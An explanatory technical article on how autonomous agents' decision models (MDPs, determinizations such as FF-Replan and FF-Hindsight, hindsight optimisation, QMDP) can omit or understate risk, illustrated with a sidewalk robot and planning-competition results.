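# Risk-aware decision making for autonomous agents: modelling known risks, and how simplified models mislead

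## What a decision model contains and where risk can drop out of it

Risk-aware decision making concerns how an autonomous agent, a machine or program that picks its own actions, should choose when some actions can end badly. Such agents include delivery robots, self-driving cars, crewless ships and software agents. Many of them use a decision model, which describes the situations the agent can be in, the actions available to it, the possible outcomes of each action and their probabilities, and how undesirable each action and outcome is. The agent calculates which action looks best and takes it. If the model omits a possible harm or gives it too little weight, that action may be dangerous, and the calculation will not reveal the danger.

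A *state* is one situation the model can represent, such as "robot on the sidewalk". An *outcome* of an action is a state that the action may lead to. Every outcome has a probability, and the probabilities for one action add up to 1. A *cost* is a number that combines whatever the designers want less of, such as time, energy and damage, on a single scale. A *policy* is a rule that says which action to take in each state. Because outcomes vary, the same policy can have a low cost on one trip and a very high cost on another. A policy's *expected cost* is the average of its possible costs, weighted by their probabilities.

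### The sidewalk robot and the Bellman equation

Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2019), in *Minimizing the Negative Side Effects of Planning with Reduced Models*, describe a robot that travels along a sidewalk next to a street. At high speed it has a 0.10 probability of sliding into the street, and at low speed 0.02. They give no costs, so the following ones are invented for illustration: a fast trip costs 10, a slow trip costs 14, and a slide adds 100 at either speed. Reading the probabilities as chances per trip, the expected costs are

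$$\text{fast: } 10 + 0.10 \times 100 = 20, \qquad \text{slow: } 14 + 0.02 \times 100 = 16.$$

Over a hundred trips, going fast would result in about ten slides and a total cost of about 2,000, while going slowly would result in about two slides and a total cost of about 1,600. So the robot should go slowly, and this holds as long as a slide costs more than 50.

One choice like this needs only arithmetic. Most agents make long runs of choices, where each action determines which choices come next, and the standard model for that is the Markov decision process (MDP). Its defining assumption is that the next state depends only on the present state and action; how the agent got there makes no difference. When the task is to reach a goal at the least expected cost, the MDP is a *stochastic shortest path problem*. The name comes from Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis, in *An Analysis of Stochastic Shortest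 Path Problems*, published in 1991, who apologised lightly for it because the problem already had three others. The problem consists of

- a set of states $S$, with a start state and one or more goal states;
- a set of actions $A$;
- a transition function $T(s,a,s')$, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$;
- a cost $C(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$, positive everywhere except at a goal, where the agent stops and pays nothing more.

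Write $V^*(s)$ for the least expected cost of getting from state $s$ to a goal. The Bellman equation ties these numbers together:

$$V^*(s) = \min_{a}\Big[\, C(s,a) + \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\, V^*(s') \Big], \qquad V^*(\text{goal}) = 0.$$

The total expected cost of each available action is its immediate cost plus the average cost that remains afterwards. The smallest of these totals is the least expected cost from the current state, and the action that gives it is the one to take.

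Three states are enough to model the robot: sidewalk, street and destination. The only action in the street is to recover and finish the trip, which costs 100, so $V^*(\text{street}) = 100$. On the sidewalk, the bracketed expression is $10 + 0.90 \times 0 + 0.10 \times 100 = 20$ for the fast action and $14 + 0.98 \times 0 + 0.02 \times 100 = 16$ for the slow one, so $V^*(\text{sidewalk}) = 16$.

In a larger problem, $V^*$ appears on both sides of the equation for every state, and it is not obvious that a solution exists or is unique. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis proved that there is exactly one solution under two conditions, plus a technical one that any finite set of actions meets. At least one policy must be *proper*, meaning that it reaches the goal with probability 1 from every state, and every policy that is not proper must have infinite cost from some state. They also showed that an agent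 can start from any guess at the values and apply the equation repeatedly, and the values will converge to the solution. *Bayesian learning for the stochastic shortest path problem* (2026) still builds on this theorem. The conditions exclude some of the cases that matter most for safety. If a slide could wreck the robot permanently, neither speed would be certain to get it to the destination, so it would have no proper policy.

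Averaging costs over outcomes can also hide risk. The cost $C(s,a)$ cannot depend on how the action turns out, so Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis use an average. If action $a$ costs $c(s,a,s')$ when it leads to $s'$, they set $C(s,a) = \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,c(s,a,s')$. For the robot, this removes the street from the model and gives a fast trip a cost of 20. The Bellman equation gives the same answer as before, but every fast trip now costs 20, whereas in the original model nine trips in ten cost 10 and one in ten costs 110. The new model can't be used to treat bad trips differently from good ones because it no longer distinguishes them.

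### Three places where risk drops out

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, wrote for engineers who assess nuclear plants and similar hazards. They defined a risk analysis as the answer to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. A decision model needs the same answers, and it then needs a rule that turns them into one score per action. The sidewalk robot can go wrong in its list of outcomes, in its scoring rule or in its probabilities, and in each case it ends up driving fast:

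| How the robot decides | Score, fast | Score, slow | Choice | Actual average cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All outcomes, correct probabilities, expected cost | 20 | 16 | slow | 16 |
| Slide missing from the list of outcomes | 10 | 14 | fast | 20 |
| Slide listed, but only the likeliest outcome scored | 10 | 14 | fast | 20 |
| Slide at high speed given probability 0.05 | 15 | 16 | fast | 20 |

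**The list of outcomes.** Designers often drop outcomes deliberately to make the planner run faster, and the result is called a *reduced model*. In the example, the deletion adds 4 to the average cost of a trip. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein devised the example to show a second effect, which does not appear in the table. A robot whose plan doesn't account for sliding into the street has no instructions for what to do there, so it has to work out a new plan while in traffic.

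**The scoring rule.** Expected cost is a much better rule than scoring only the most likely outcome, but it can hide the difference between a steady moderate cost and a small chance of a large one. A third option for the robot might be a detour away from the street that always costs 16. Going slowly costs 14 on 98 trips in a hundred and 114 on the other two, so its expected cost is also 16, and the rule rates the two options as equal. Kaplan and Garrick objected to defining risk as probability *times* consequence because multiplying equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance. They preferred probability *and* consequence. *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich, 2017) gives a more serious example, a conservation policy whose expected reward is good even though the species dies out a quarter of the time.

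How much this matters depends on who bears the cost. A company with ten thousand robots bears something very close to the average cost, including slides, so it has little reason to prefer the detour if 100 is the full cost of a slide. Someone in the street when a robot slides into it bears the consequences of that one slide, not the average. Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, ask whether a passenger would be content to hear that a self-driving car does not crash in its "average behavior". They accept expected cost where there is no long tail of rare, very large costs. Elsewhere they want a different *risk measure*, a rule that reduces the whole spread of costs to one number and can give more weight to the worst outcomes.

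**The probabilities.** Somebody has to estimate the 0.10. Suppose the designers know the figure for low speed and estimate the one for high speed from twenty test runs, using the share of runs that end in a slide. The robot will then drive fast whenever the estimate is below 0.06, which means whenever the tests produce one slide or none. With a true probability of 0.10, the chance of that is

$$0.9^{20} + 20 \times 0.1 \times 0.9^{19} \approx 0.39.$$

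So about four times in ten, honest testing and a complete list of outcomes still lead to the wrong speed. Kaplan and Garrick would have the designers state their doubt as a probability distribution over the true frequency of slides. That is good practice, but the spread of the distribution doesn't affect the choice of an agent that minimises the expected cost of one trip, because that cost is linear in the slide probability and so depends only on the distribution's mean. For the doubt to affect the choice, the agent has to treat it differently. It could, for instance, keep an *ambiguity set*, a collection of probability models that it regards as possible, and guard against the worst of them.

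### Two meanings of "risk-aware"

Researchers use "risk-aware" in two senses. Sometimes they mean that the model contains the dangerous outcomes. Kaya, Gezer and colleagues (2026) use the word roughly this way in *Risk-Aware Obstacle Avoidance Algorithm for Real-Time Applications*. Their planner for crewless surface vessels estimates the probability of collision and of grounding along each stretch of a route, then minimises a weighted sum of route length and hazard. They ran fifty simulated trials at each weighting. With nearly all the weight on distance, routes averaged 109 units in length and had an average hazard probability of 0.154. With more weight on hazard, the averages were 118 and 0.041, and with most of the weight on hazard, they were 142 and zero. The hazard is in the model and changes the route, but it still enters as a sum, and an average can hide individual runs that are much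 more dangerous. At the setting that averaged 0.041, the worst of the fifty runs had a hazard probability of about 0.50.

Other researchers use "risk-aware" to mean that the agent gives bad outcomes more weight than an average would. *Risk-Aware General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* (Santos, Vital and colleagues, 2026) defines a risk-aware MDP as one that replaces the expectation with a risk measure. The ordinary MDP is the special case in which that measure is the expectation. In the paper's example, a robot wants to explore three rooms as evenly as possible, but one of the passages may damage it beyond repair. A nearly risk-neutral robot tries the passage, while a sufficiently cautious one keeps to the two safe rooms, even though both use the same model with the same probability of damage. *When Information is Worth the Risk* (Srivastava, 2026) makes this separation between the model's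 probabilities and the agent's caution explicit for robots that explore hazardous places. Its method reweights probabilities only when it values an action, and leaves the physical probabilities of harm unchanged.

A complete MDP that minimises expected cost is therefore risk-aware only in what it contains. Wang and Chapman (2022), in *Risk-averse autonomous systems*, would call it *risk-neutral*, because it ignores everything about the distribution of costs except the mean. Both labels fit the sidewalk robot that scores 20 against 16, which takes full account of the slide but has no special aversion to it.

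Raising the penalty for a slide from 100 to 300 would make this robot more careful without changing the rule, and designers often do this. The method is crude because the robot still averages, and the new penalty no longer corresponds to any real damage. Majumdar and Pavone warn that such "cost function hacking" can lead to irrational behaviour.

A cautious decision rule cannot make up for a gap in the model, either. If the model omits the slide, a fast trip always costs 10 and a slow one always costs 14. Every sensible rule then picks the fast trip, even one based only on the worst case, because the worst outcome in the model is an uneventful arrival.

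### Known and unknown unknowns

In a presidential address to the main American association for artificial intelligence, Dietterich argued that a designer cannot put every possible outcome into a model. He separates *known unknowns*, the uncertain things that a system's model represents and the system can reason about, from *unknown unknowns*, which the model leaves out entirely. The sidewalk robot's slide is a known unknown because the model includes it and gives it a probability, even though nobody can say whether it will happen on the next trip.

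Part of Dietterich's argument comes from two old problems in AI research. The qualification problem is that nobody can list all the conditions an action depends on. To start, a car needs fuel, a charged battery, working parts and no potato in the tail pipe. The ramification problem is that nobody can list all of an action's consequences. Dietterich adds that a complete model would be undesirable even if it were possible. A learned model's error grows with its complexity and shrinks with the amount of training data, so a model of everything would need an impossible amount of data. This objection applies only to learned models, but the qualification and ramification problems also affect models written by hand. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects Due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar also call incompleteness inevitable in both kinds of model.

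Demski and Garrabrant (*Embedded Agency*, 2019) reach a similar conclusion from size alone. An agent is part of the world it acts in, so it is smaller than that world and cannot hold an accurate, detailed copy of it. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, 2025) formalize this idea mathematically. In their model, the environment runs the agent as one of its computations and always has more capacity than the agent.

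These arguments are convincing about complete models of the world, but they don't justify leaving out a hazard that somebody can already name. No theorem prevents a designer from including a slide in a sidewalk robot's model. Whether a hazard is known also depends on who is meant to know it. If the designers delete the slide to save computing time, they still know about it, but for the robot it becomes an unmodelled hazard like any other. Kaplan and Garrick give the example of a man in Los Angeles who had a rattlesnake in his mailbox. If asked, he would have said that of course there was no risk in putting his hand in, but the people who put the snake there knew there was.

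For hazards nobody has thought of, Kaplan and Garrick propose an extra category called "other", with a probability estimated from how long the system has run without a surprise. If no value of that probability is favoured in advance, 98 uneventful trips put the chance of a surprise on the next trip at 1 in 100. A surprise that costs 100 then adds 1 to the expected cost of either trip, bringing it to 21 for a fast trip and 17 for a slow one, so the robot still drives slowly. Kaplan and Garrick made the same point against critics of nuclear power, arguing that a limitation that affects every option equally is no reason to prefer one option over another. The extra category can affect the robot's choice only if someone has grounds to think that surprises are more common at high speed, or if staying in the depot is one of the actions.

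## Planning with unlikely outcomes left out

Designers delete outcomes because complete models soon become too large to solve. The Bellman equation has one unknown value for every state, and the number of states grows exponentially with the number of things the agent tracks. Suppose a delivery robot tracks thirty yes-or-no facts, such as whether a gate is open or a parcel is on board. Each combination of answers is a separate state, so there are $2^{30}$ states, about a billion. Ten more facts make it about a trillion. Pineda and Zilberstein (2017) note in *Generalizing the Role of Determinization in Probabilistic Planning* that an optimal policy may have to cover a number of states proportional to the total number of states. For problems written in the usual compact languages, even deciding whether a plan exists is EXPTIME-complete, so every algorithm takes exponential time on some of them.

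Planning is much easier without chance. If each action has two possible outcomes, a trip of twenty actions can unfold in $2^{20}$ ways, about a million, and the planner has to prepare for the states along all of them. A *determinization* is a reduced model in which every action has exactly one outcome, so the trip can unfold in only one way and the plan is a list of twenty actions. Researchers in "classical" planning, which deals with problems without chance, had already written very fast software for such models.

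Real actions don't always have their modelled outcome, so an agent that uses a determinization also needs *replanning*. When it reaches a state its plan does not cover, it computes a new plan from there.

### FF-Replan and the 2004 competition

The best-known program of this type is FF-Replan, which Yoon, Fern and Givan (2007), in *FF-Replan*, describe as follows:

1. Rewrite the problem so that every action has one certain outcome, and discard the probabilities.
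2. Give the rewritten problem to FF, a fast classical planner, which returns a list of actions leading from the current state to the goal.
3. Run through the list in the rewritten model, and store each state along the way with its action.
4. Take the stored action for the current state in the real environment, and observe the state that results.
5. Stop if that state is a goal. If it is in the store, go back to step 4. Otherwise go back to step 2 and plan again from there.

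The program has two versions, which rewrite actions differently. The *most-likely-outcome* version keeps only the most probable outcome of each action. The *all-outcomes* version turns each outcome into a separate action. For the sidewalk robot, "go fast" becomes "go fast and arrive" and "go fast and slide", and FF can use either one in a plan. When the robot carries out either action, it goes fast, and either outcome may follow.

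The most-likely-outcome version of FF-Replan won the first International Probabilistic Planning Competition in 2004. Ten planners from seven groups took part. A server simulated the environment, and each planner had fifteen minutes to make thirty attempts at each problem. The win was a surprise because most entrants had built MDP solvers, which weigh outcomes by their probabilities, while FF-Replan discarded the probabilities. Yoon and colleagues themselves called FF-Replan a strawman with "obvious shortcomings" and hoped their paper would soon lead to its "dethroning".

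In *The First Probabilistic Track of the International Planning Competition*, the organisers (Younes, Littman and colleagues, 2005) put the win down mainly to "a disproportionate number of noisy classical planning problems". In a noisy block-stacking puzzle, for example, the agent sometimes drops a block on the table and has to pick it up again. Such failures cause short delays, and replanning handles them well.

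The organisers had also designed some problems to defeat planners that ignore uncertainty. A pair of driving problems shows how much depends on whether the agent can recover. In one of them, a car can take a route with spare tyres at some of its stops or a route with none, and a flat tyre without a spare ends the trip for good. Both versions of FF-Replan reached the goal in 7 of 30 attempts, while the best competitor reached it in all 30. In the other problem the driver can call for a spare tyre at a price, and both versions succeeded every time. (Yoon and colleagues ran the all-outcomes version on the 2004 problems after the competition.)

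They also ran it on the problems from the next competition, in 2006, where it had a higher success rate than the official winner in eight of nine groups. Several of those groups contained situations that a planner could not recover from. On one set of driving problems, the program succeeded in 82 percent of attempts. Its makers found that many of these problems did not require a careful choice of route, and that on those that did, the car had apparently been lucky and not had a flat tire. They concluded that most of the competition problems had not tested the full difficulty of planning under uncertainty, so a planner could score very well on them while ignoring a hazard that seldom mattered.

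### The sidewalk robot without the slide

At either speed the sidewalk robot will most likely arrive safely, so a most-likely-outcome planner deletes the slide, compares 10 with 14 and drives fast. If a slide adds a cost of $L$, the expected costs in the full model are

$$\text{fast: } 10 + 0.10L, \qquad \text{slow: } 14 + 0.02L.$$

These are equal when $0.08L = 4$, which gives the threshold of 50. The reduced model always selects high speed because it does not include $L$. If a slide costs less than 50, the model gives the wrong cost for both speeds but still selects the right one. If a slide costs more, the model selects the wrong speed, and the expected cost of each trip is $0.08L - 4$ higher than it should be. With $L = 1{,}000$, the expected cost is 110 instead of 34. This kind of loss has no upper limit. Pineda and Zilberstein (2019), in *Probabilistic Planning with Reduced Models*,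 warn that plans based on determinization can be "arbitrarily worse" than the optimal plan.

The cost of 100 for a slide already assumes the best available recovery from the street, so replanning after the slide doesn't reduce it. The mistake was to go fast on the sidewalk, and the robot has already made it by the time it replans.

The robot doesn't improve with experience either. FF-Replan does step 1 only once, before the agent starts moving, and makes all its later plans with the same simplified model. If the robot keeps using that model, it will make an emergency plan after every slide and set off at high speed again on the next trip.

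The problem is worse if a slide wrecks the robot, because the street is then a *dead end*, a state with no path to the goal, and a planner that starts from there finds no plan. The robot completes 90 of every 100 trips if it drives fast and 98 if it drives slowly. Because there is no proper policy, both speeds have infinite expected cost, and the Bellman equation can't be used to choose between them. Pineda and Zilberstein use a standard remedy, which is to cap the cost of every state at a fixed amount $D$. With their value of 500, a fast trip costs $10 + 0.10 \times 500 = 60$ and a slow one $14 + 0.02 \times 500 = 24$, so the slow trip again has the lower expected cost in the full model. But someone has to choose the cap, and with any value below 50 the planner would choose the fast trip. The cap has no effect in the determinized model, because no trip in that model ends in a wreck.

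### Which problems defeat replanning

Little and Thiébaux (2007), in *Probabilistic planning vs replanning*, set out to identify the problems on which a replanner does worse than a planner that uses the probabilities. They called these problems *probabilistically interesting*. A blog post, *Probabilistically interesting planning problems* (2018), summarises their conditions informally. There must be more than one path to the goal, and the agent's choices must affect which path it ends up on, because a better planner can't help if luck alone decides. There must also be a dead end that is avoidable in a non-trivial way. This means that at some point the agent must have two actions that both leave it a chance of reaching the goal, one of them with a higher risk of the dead end. If the riskier action could never lead to the goal, even a planner that ignores probabilities would reject it.

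Their smallest example is a person stuck on a roof after the ladder has fallen. If the person calls for help, somebody will certainly put the ladder back. The person can also climb down without it, which ends in a fatal fall with probability 0.4 in Thiébaux and Little's code for the problem. Climbing down without the ladder takes one action, while calling for help and then using the ladder takes two.

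A most-likely-outcome planner leaves out the possibility of a fall, so it chooses to climb down, which takes one action, over calling for help, which takes two. An all-outcomes planner that counts actions makes the same choice, because it can put "climb down and survive" in its plan as an action. The climber dies four times in ten, and replanning is then impossible, whereas calling for help always gets the climber down safely.

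Little and Thiébaux also considered an all-outcomes model that gives each outcome with probability $p$ a cost of $-\ln p$, so less likely outcomes have higher costs. Climbing down safely has a cost of $-\ln 0.6 \approx 0.51$, while the two certain steps with the ladder have a total cost of 0. The planner now correctly chooses to call for help.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities gives the logarithm of their product, so the planner chooses the single most probable sequence of outcomes that ends at the goal. That isn't always the plan with the best chance of success. Suppose one action can lead to the goal by either of two routes, each with probability 0.45, and another can lead there by only one route, with probability 0.6. The first action succeeds 90 percent of the time, but the planner chooses the second because it compares 0.45 with 0.6.

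The conditions are useful for spotting problems in which a replanner may never reach the goal, but they miss problems in which it reaches the goal at too high a cost. If the sidewalk robot can recover from a slide, its problem contains no dead end and so fails the last condition, yet the replanner's cost is still 4 higher than necessary on every trip. Conversely, Pineda and Zilberstein (2017) found that a determinization can optimally solve Triangle Tireworld, a well-known driving problem, if it keeps the right outcome, even though the problem counts as probabilistically interesting.

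### Keeping the likeliest outcome or keeping them all

The all-outcomes version has a mathematical property that the most-likely-outcome version lacks. If the planner finds the cheapest plan in the all-outcomes model, the cost of that plan is never higher than the true optimal expected cost. Write $V_{\text{all}}(s)$ for the cost of the cheapest plan from state $s$ in that model. It satisfies

$$V_{\text{all}}(s) = \min_{a}\ \min_{s':\,T(s,a,s')>0} \Big[\, C(s,a) + V_{\text{all}}(s') \Big].$$

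This is the Bellman equation, except that it uses the best of the possible next states instead of averaging over them, so the planner acts as if it could choose the outcome of each action.

$V_{\text{all}}(s)$ can't exceed $V^*(s)$. If an agent follows the optimal policy from $s$ many times, its trips vary in cost and average $V^*(s)$, so at least one possible trip has a cost of at most $V^*(s)$. Every step of that trip is an action followed by one of its possible outcomes, so the all-outcomes planner can use the whole trip as a plan, and its lowest-cost plan has that cost or less. For the sidewalk robot, $V_{\text{all}} = 10$ and $V^* = 16$.

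Such an underestimate can be useful because many algorithms that solve the full model need a starting guess that is never too high. Pineda and Zilberstein use the all-outcomes cost for this in their 2019 experiments. FF-Replan doesn't guarantee an underestimate, because FF looks for a plan quickly and may not find the one with the lowest cost.

A low estimate of the cost is no protection against a bad choice of action. An example in the 2019 paper has two actions that each cost 1 to take. Action A then leads to a further cost of 10 with probability 0.9 or 100 with probability 0.1. Action B leads to a further cost of 5 or 95 with equal probability. The expected totals are

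$$\text{A: } 1 + 0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times 100 = 20, \qquad \text{B: } 1 + 0.5 \times 5 + 0.5 \times 95 = 51.$$

An all-outcomes planner compares the best case of A, which is 11, with the best case of B, which is 6. It chooses B because 6 is lower, even though B's average is two and a half times A's.

The most-likely-outcome version can make the cost too low or too high. For the sidewalk robot, the cost comes out too low, at 10. It comes out too high when an action will probably fail but can be repeated until it succeeds. This happens in Zenotravel, a set of competition problems about air travel. The agent has to repeat the final step of each action until it succeeds, and for one action the chance of success is only 1 in 25 per try. If each try costs 1, that step costs 25 on average. In the all-outcomes model it costs 1, because the planner can choose the successful outcome on the first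 try. In the most-likely-outcome model every try fails, so the cost is infinite and no plan exists. On the Zenotravel problem in the 2004 competition, the most-likely-outcome version of FF-Replan failed all thirty attempts, and the all-outcomes version succeeded in all thirty. The all-outcomes model's low estimate did no harm there because a failed try only takes time.

Yoon and colleagues proposed hindsight planning as an improvement. It draws the outcomes at random before planning, so the planner cannot choose which ones occur.

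### Losses on a racetrack

Pineda and Zilberstein measured how much leaving outcomes out worsens performance on a simulated racetrack, a standard test problem. The car moves on a grid and can change its speed by at most one unit in each direction per move. Sometimes it slips and its speed stays the same, and sometimes its acceleration is off by one unit in one direction. The aim is to reach the finish line in as few moves as possible.

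For each of three tracks they searched for the best possible determinization and for the best model with up to two outcomes per action. To keep the search manageable, they treated symmetrical actions alike. They also simulated an all-outcomes planner. All the planners made new plans when something unexpected happened. The table gives the increase in average cost over the optimal policy for the full model:

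| Track | States | Best one-outcome model | Best two-outcome model | All-outcomes model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small | 239 | 9.2% | 5.4% | 126.8% |
| Medium | 2,219 | 28.2% | 7.4% | 118.6% |
| Large | 24,587 | 48.9% | 11.5% | 102.8% |

The figures for the one-outcome model come from the best determinization available, so choosing different outcomes would not have reduced them. On the large track, any planner limited to one outcome per action does at least 49 percent worse than optimal. Allowing a second outcome per action removes about three quarters of that loss.

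The all-outcomes planner more than doubles the cost on every track because it treats accidental acceleration as a move it can choose. When the driver chooses not to accelerate, there is a small chance that the car speeds up anyway, in any direction. The planner can therefore adopt a plan in which the car never tries to accelerate and relies on these accidents to reach the finish.

Including more outcomes in a model does not always give a better plan. A further experiment tested plans for three different finish lines on a track with about 35,000 states. The outcomes to include were chosen by testing models on a smaller track. Adding a second outcome for some actions lowered the average cost for two of the finish lines but raised it slightly for the third, from 23.83 to 24.09. The optimal cost for that finish line was 20.00.

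Determinization makes planning faster. *Planning Under Uncertainty Using Reduced Models* (Pineda and Zilberstein, 2014), an earlier study of the same kind of problem, found that a good solver needed between 3.5 and 4.9 seconds to plan with the full model, while the determinized planner needed between 2 and 5 milliseconds in total. The study then compared total costs, counting each second of planning as one move of the car. It also counted the cost of stopping the car whenever the determinized planner replanned, since that planner had no action ready. The determinized planner's total cost was lower than the full model's at one finish line (18.8 against 19.3) but higher at the other two (18.8 against 17.9, and 26.1 against 21.9).

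When the agent has to plan on the move and mistakes only waste time, the crude model can be a reasonable choice. In harder problems, the full model may take far longer than a few seconds to solve, which strengthens the case for determinization. In the dissertation abstract *Probabilistic Replanning with Guarantees*, Schmalz describes replanners as state of the art for producing a usable solution quickly, but adds that current ones cannot guarantee that the solution is optimal or that it leads to the goal.

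### Flat tyres and the choice of outcome

In Triangle Tireworld, a car has to cross a triangular road map, and each move may give it a flat tyre. After a flat, it can continue only if the location it has reached has a spare, so a bad choice of route can strand it permanently. Only one route has spares at every stop, and it is not the shortest. A determinization of this problem keeps either the flat tyre or the safe arrival.

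The 2019 paper tested both on ten maps of increasing size, with fifty attempts at each. These are the numbers of successful trips:

| Planned-for outcome | Map 1 | Map 2 | Map 3 | Maps 4 to 9 | Map 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flat tyre | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 each | 28 |
| No flat tyre | 30 | 10 | 4 | 0 each | 0 |

A planner that assumes a flat tire after every move can reach the goal in its model only by the route with spares at every stop, which is also the best route in reality. Its failures on the largest map happened because it ran out of time. A planner that assumes no flats doesn't account for spares, so it takes a shorter route and gets stranded. Both planners replanned, but replanning can't help once the car is stranded.

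The paper gives the probability of a flat as 60 percent in one sentence and implies 40 percent in another. The correct figure is almost certainly 40 percent, because the code for the problem, printed in the 2014 paper, uses 0.4 and the results fit that value. With a 40 percent chance of a flat, a route with one, three or five stops that lack a spare would succeed about 60, 22 or 8 percent of the time. The planner that assumed no flats succeeded on 60, 20 and 8 percent of its attempts at the first three maps.

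The safe arrival was therefore the most likely outcome, so the usual rule of keeping only the most likely outcome picks the model that fails. A later experiment used the competition's version of the problem, in which a flat has probability 0.5. The two outcomes are then equally likely, and an arbitrary detail of the software determines which one the planner keeps. The most-likely-outcome version of FF-Replan happened to plan for flats, and it succeeded on every attempt. The authors expect that it would have done much worse if the tie had gone the other way.

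Pineda and Zilberstein warn against always keeping the worst outcome when simplifying a model. That rule works very well in Triangle Tireworld but would work poorly on the racetrack. If slipping is the worst outcome and the model assumes that the car always slips, a stationary car can never get moving.

Even the sidewalk robot would choose badly under this rule. If every trip ends in a slide, a fast trip has a cost of 110 and a slow one 114, so the robot drives fast. Driving slowly is better only because it makes a slide less likely, and a model in which slides always happen leaves that advantage out. In Triangle Tireworld, by contrast, the car can recover from the worst outcome at some locations but not at others, so planning for that outcome steers it towards the locations where it can recover.

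The researchers found no general rule for which outcomes to keep, so they had a program search for them. The program takes a small problem from a group, builds every possible determinization, and tests each in a simulation with the true probabilities. Among the determinizations that succeed most often, it picks the one with the lowest average cost, then uses the same choice of outcomes for the larger problems in the group. It chose the flat tyre outcome in Triangle Tireworld and the success outcome in Zenotravel. For a block-stacking puzzle, it assumed that two kinds of action always fail and three always succeed, which no simple rule would have suggested.

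The search took about two minutes at most, but it depends on a simulation that includes the hazard, so someone has to model the hazard first. Some problems also have no good determinization. In a puzzle where blocks can explode and destroy whatever is beneath them, the determinization the program chose had no success on seven of ten problems. The planner did well only when it could plan for up to three departures from the expected outcomes.

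## Planning as if the future were known or average

A planner that models every outcome of every action with its correct probability can still choose badly if it plans as though it will learn something before it really does, or if it replaces an uncertain quantity with its average. Both shortcuts greatly reduce computation, but they can make a risky action look better than it is.

### Hindsight optimisation

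*Hindsight optimisation* scores an action by what it would cost an agent that could foresee how everything afterwards turns out. Yoon, Fern and colleagues (2008), in *Probabilistic Planning via Determinization in Hindsight*, used it to build FF-Hindsight, a successor to FF-Replan. In each state, the program does the following:

1. Draw a set of possible futures at random. Each future fixes how every action will turn out at every time step, as if someone had rolled all the dice beforehand and written down the results.
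2. Take each available action and each state it may lead to, and find the cheapest plan from that state in each future.
3. Average these costs over the futures, weight the resulting states by their probabilities, and add the cost of the action.
4. Carry out the action with the lowest total, then start again from the state that results.

Each future is deterministic, so a fast classical planner can plan for it. But harmful outcomes still count in proportion to their probability, so the sidewalk robot correctly drives slowly.

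The method can fail when an important choice comes later. Suppose a robot at a junction can take a safe route that costs 30 or enter a passage that ends at two unmarked doors. The passage route costs 10 in total if the robot opens the right door and 100 if it opens the wrong one. Each door is equally likely to be the right one, and the robot can't turn back. The passage's expected cost is $0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 100 = 55$, so the robot should take the safe route.

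In every sampled future, however, the planner can see which door is right and opens it. The passage therefore has a cost of 10 in each future, so its hindsight score is 10 no matter how many futures are drawn. The robot enters the passage and incurs an average cost of 55 instead of 30.

If the two doors were at the junction, the planner would make the right choice. It would score each door as a separate first action, get 55 for both, and take the safe route, because it assumes it will know the future only for choices after the first action.

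The error always goes in the same direction. Write $C(\pi, F)$ for the cost of policy $\pi$ in future $F$. In any one future, the cheapest policy for that future costs no more than any other policy $\pi$. Averaging over futures preserves this, so

$$\mathbb{E}_F\Big[\min_{\pi'} C(\pi',F)\Big] \le \mathbb{E}_F\big[C(\pi,F)\big].$$

The left side doesn't depend on $\pi$, so the inequality also holds for the policy with the lowest expected cost:

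$$\mathbb{E}_F\Big[\min_{\pi} C(\pi,F)\Big] \le \min_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}_F\big[C(\pi,F)\big].$$

The left side is the hindsight score, which is 10 in the passage, and the right side is the true optimal cost, which is 55. The two are equal if a single policy has the lowest cost in every future, because knowing the future then doesn't reduce the cost.

Even with this flaw, FF-Hindsight handles danger much better than FF-Replan. In 2010, Yoon, Ruml and colleagues, in *Improving Determinization in Hindsight for Online Probabilistic Planning*, ran both on the 2004 competition problems and on Little and Thiébaux's problems. FF-Hindsight used twenty futures per decision, and each planner had thirty minutes for thirty attempts at a problem. These are some of the numbers of successful attempts:

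| Problem | FF-Replan | FF-Hindsight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exploding blocks | 3 | 28 |
| Driving with few spare tyres | 7 | 18 |
| Stranded on a roof | 19 | 30 |
| A large box-delivery problem | 30 | 10 |

The first three problems have dead ends, and FF-Hindsight often found the longer, safer way to the goal. In the exploding blocks puzzle, for example, it made the dangerous block harmless first. Box delivery has no dead ends, but FF-Hindsight ran out of time on it because its computation at each step grows with the number of actions times the number of futures. Over all twenty competition problems, FF-Hindsight succeeded 365 times out of 600, compared with 414 for FF-Replan.

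An improved version, FF-Hindsight+, succeeded 468 times. It saves time by considering only actions that begin the chosen plan in at least one sampled future, but this means that foresight can also distort the choice of first action. Yoon and colleagues describe a state with one safe action, which always leads to the goal but takes an extra step, and many gambles that each reach the goal at once with probability 0.5 and otherwise lead to a dead end. The safe action begins the shortest plan only in a future where every gamble fails. With ten independent gambles, that happens in one future in 1,024, so a sample of twenty futures has only about a 2 percent chance of including one. Otherwise, the planner never considers the safe action. The shortcut improved results in their tests, but it works worst where many gambles offer a faster route to the goal.

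### QMDP and the value of looking

Unlike the agents described so far, an agent in a *partially observable* MDP, or POMDP, cannot always see which state it is in. It receives observations, such as camera images, and maintains a *belief*, which assigns a probability to each state it might be in. An exact planner has to prepare for every belief that later observations could produce, which usually takes far too much computation.

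Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling (1995), in *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments*, introduced a shortcut called QMDP. The planner first solves the problem as if the agent could see the state. Write $Q(s,a)$ for the bracketed total that the Bellman equation then gives for action $a$ in state $s$. The planner averages these totals using the belief $b$, and the agent takes the action with the lowest result:

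$$Q(b,a) = \sum_s b(s)\,Q(s,a).$$

QMDP assumes that all uncertainty about the state disappears after one step, as *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (2014) explains. It picks the best later actions separately for each possible state and then averages the results, so it is optimistic for the same reason as hindsight optimisation. It is less optimistic than hindsight optimisation because it assumes the planner will know the hidden state, but not how future random events will turn out.

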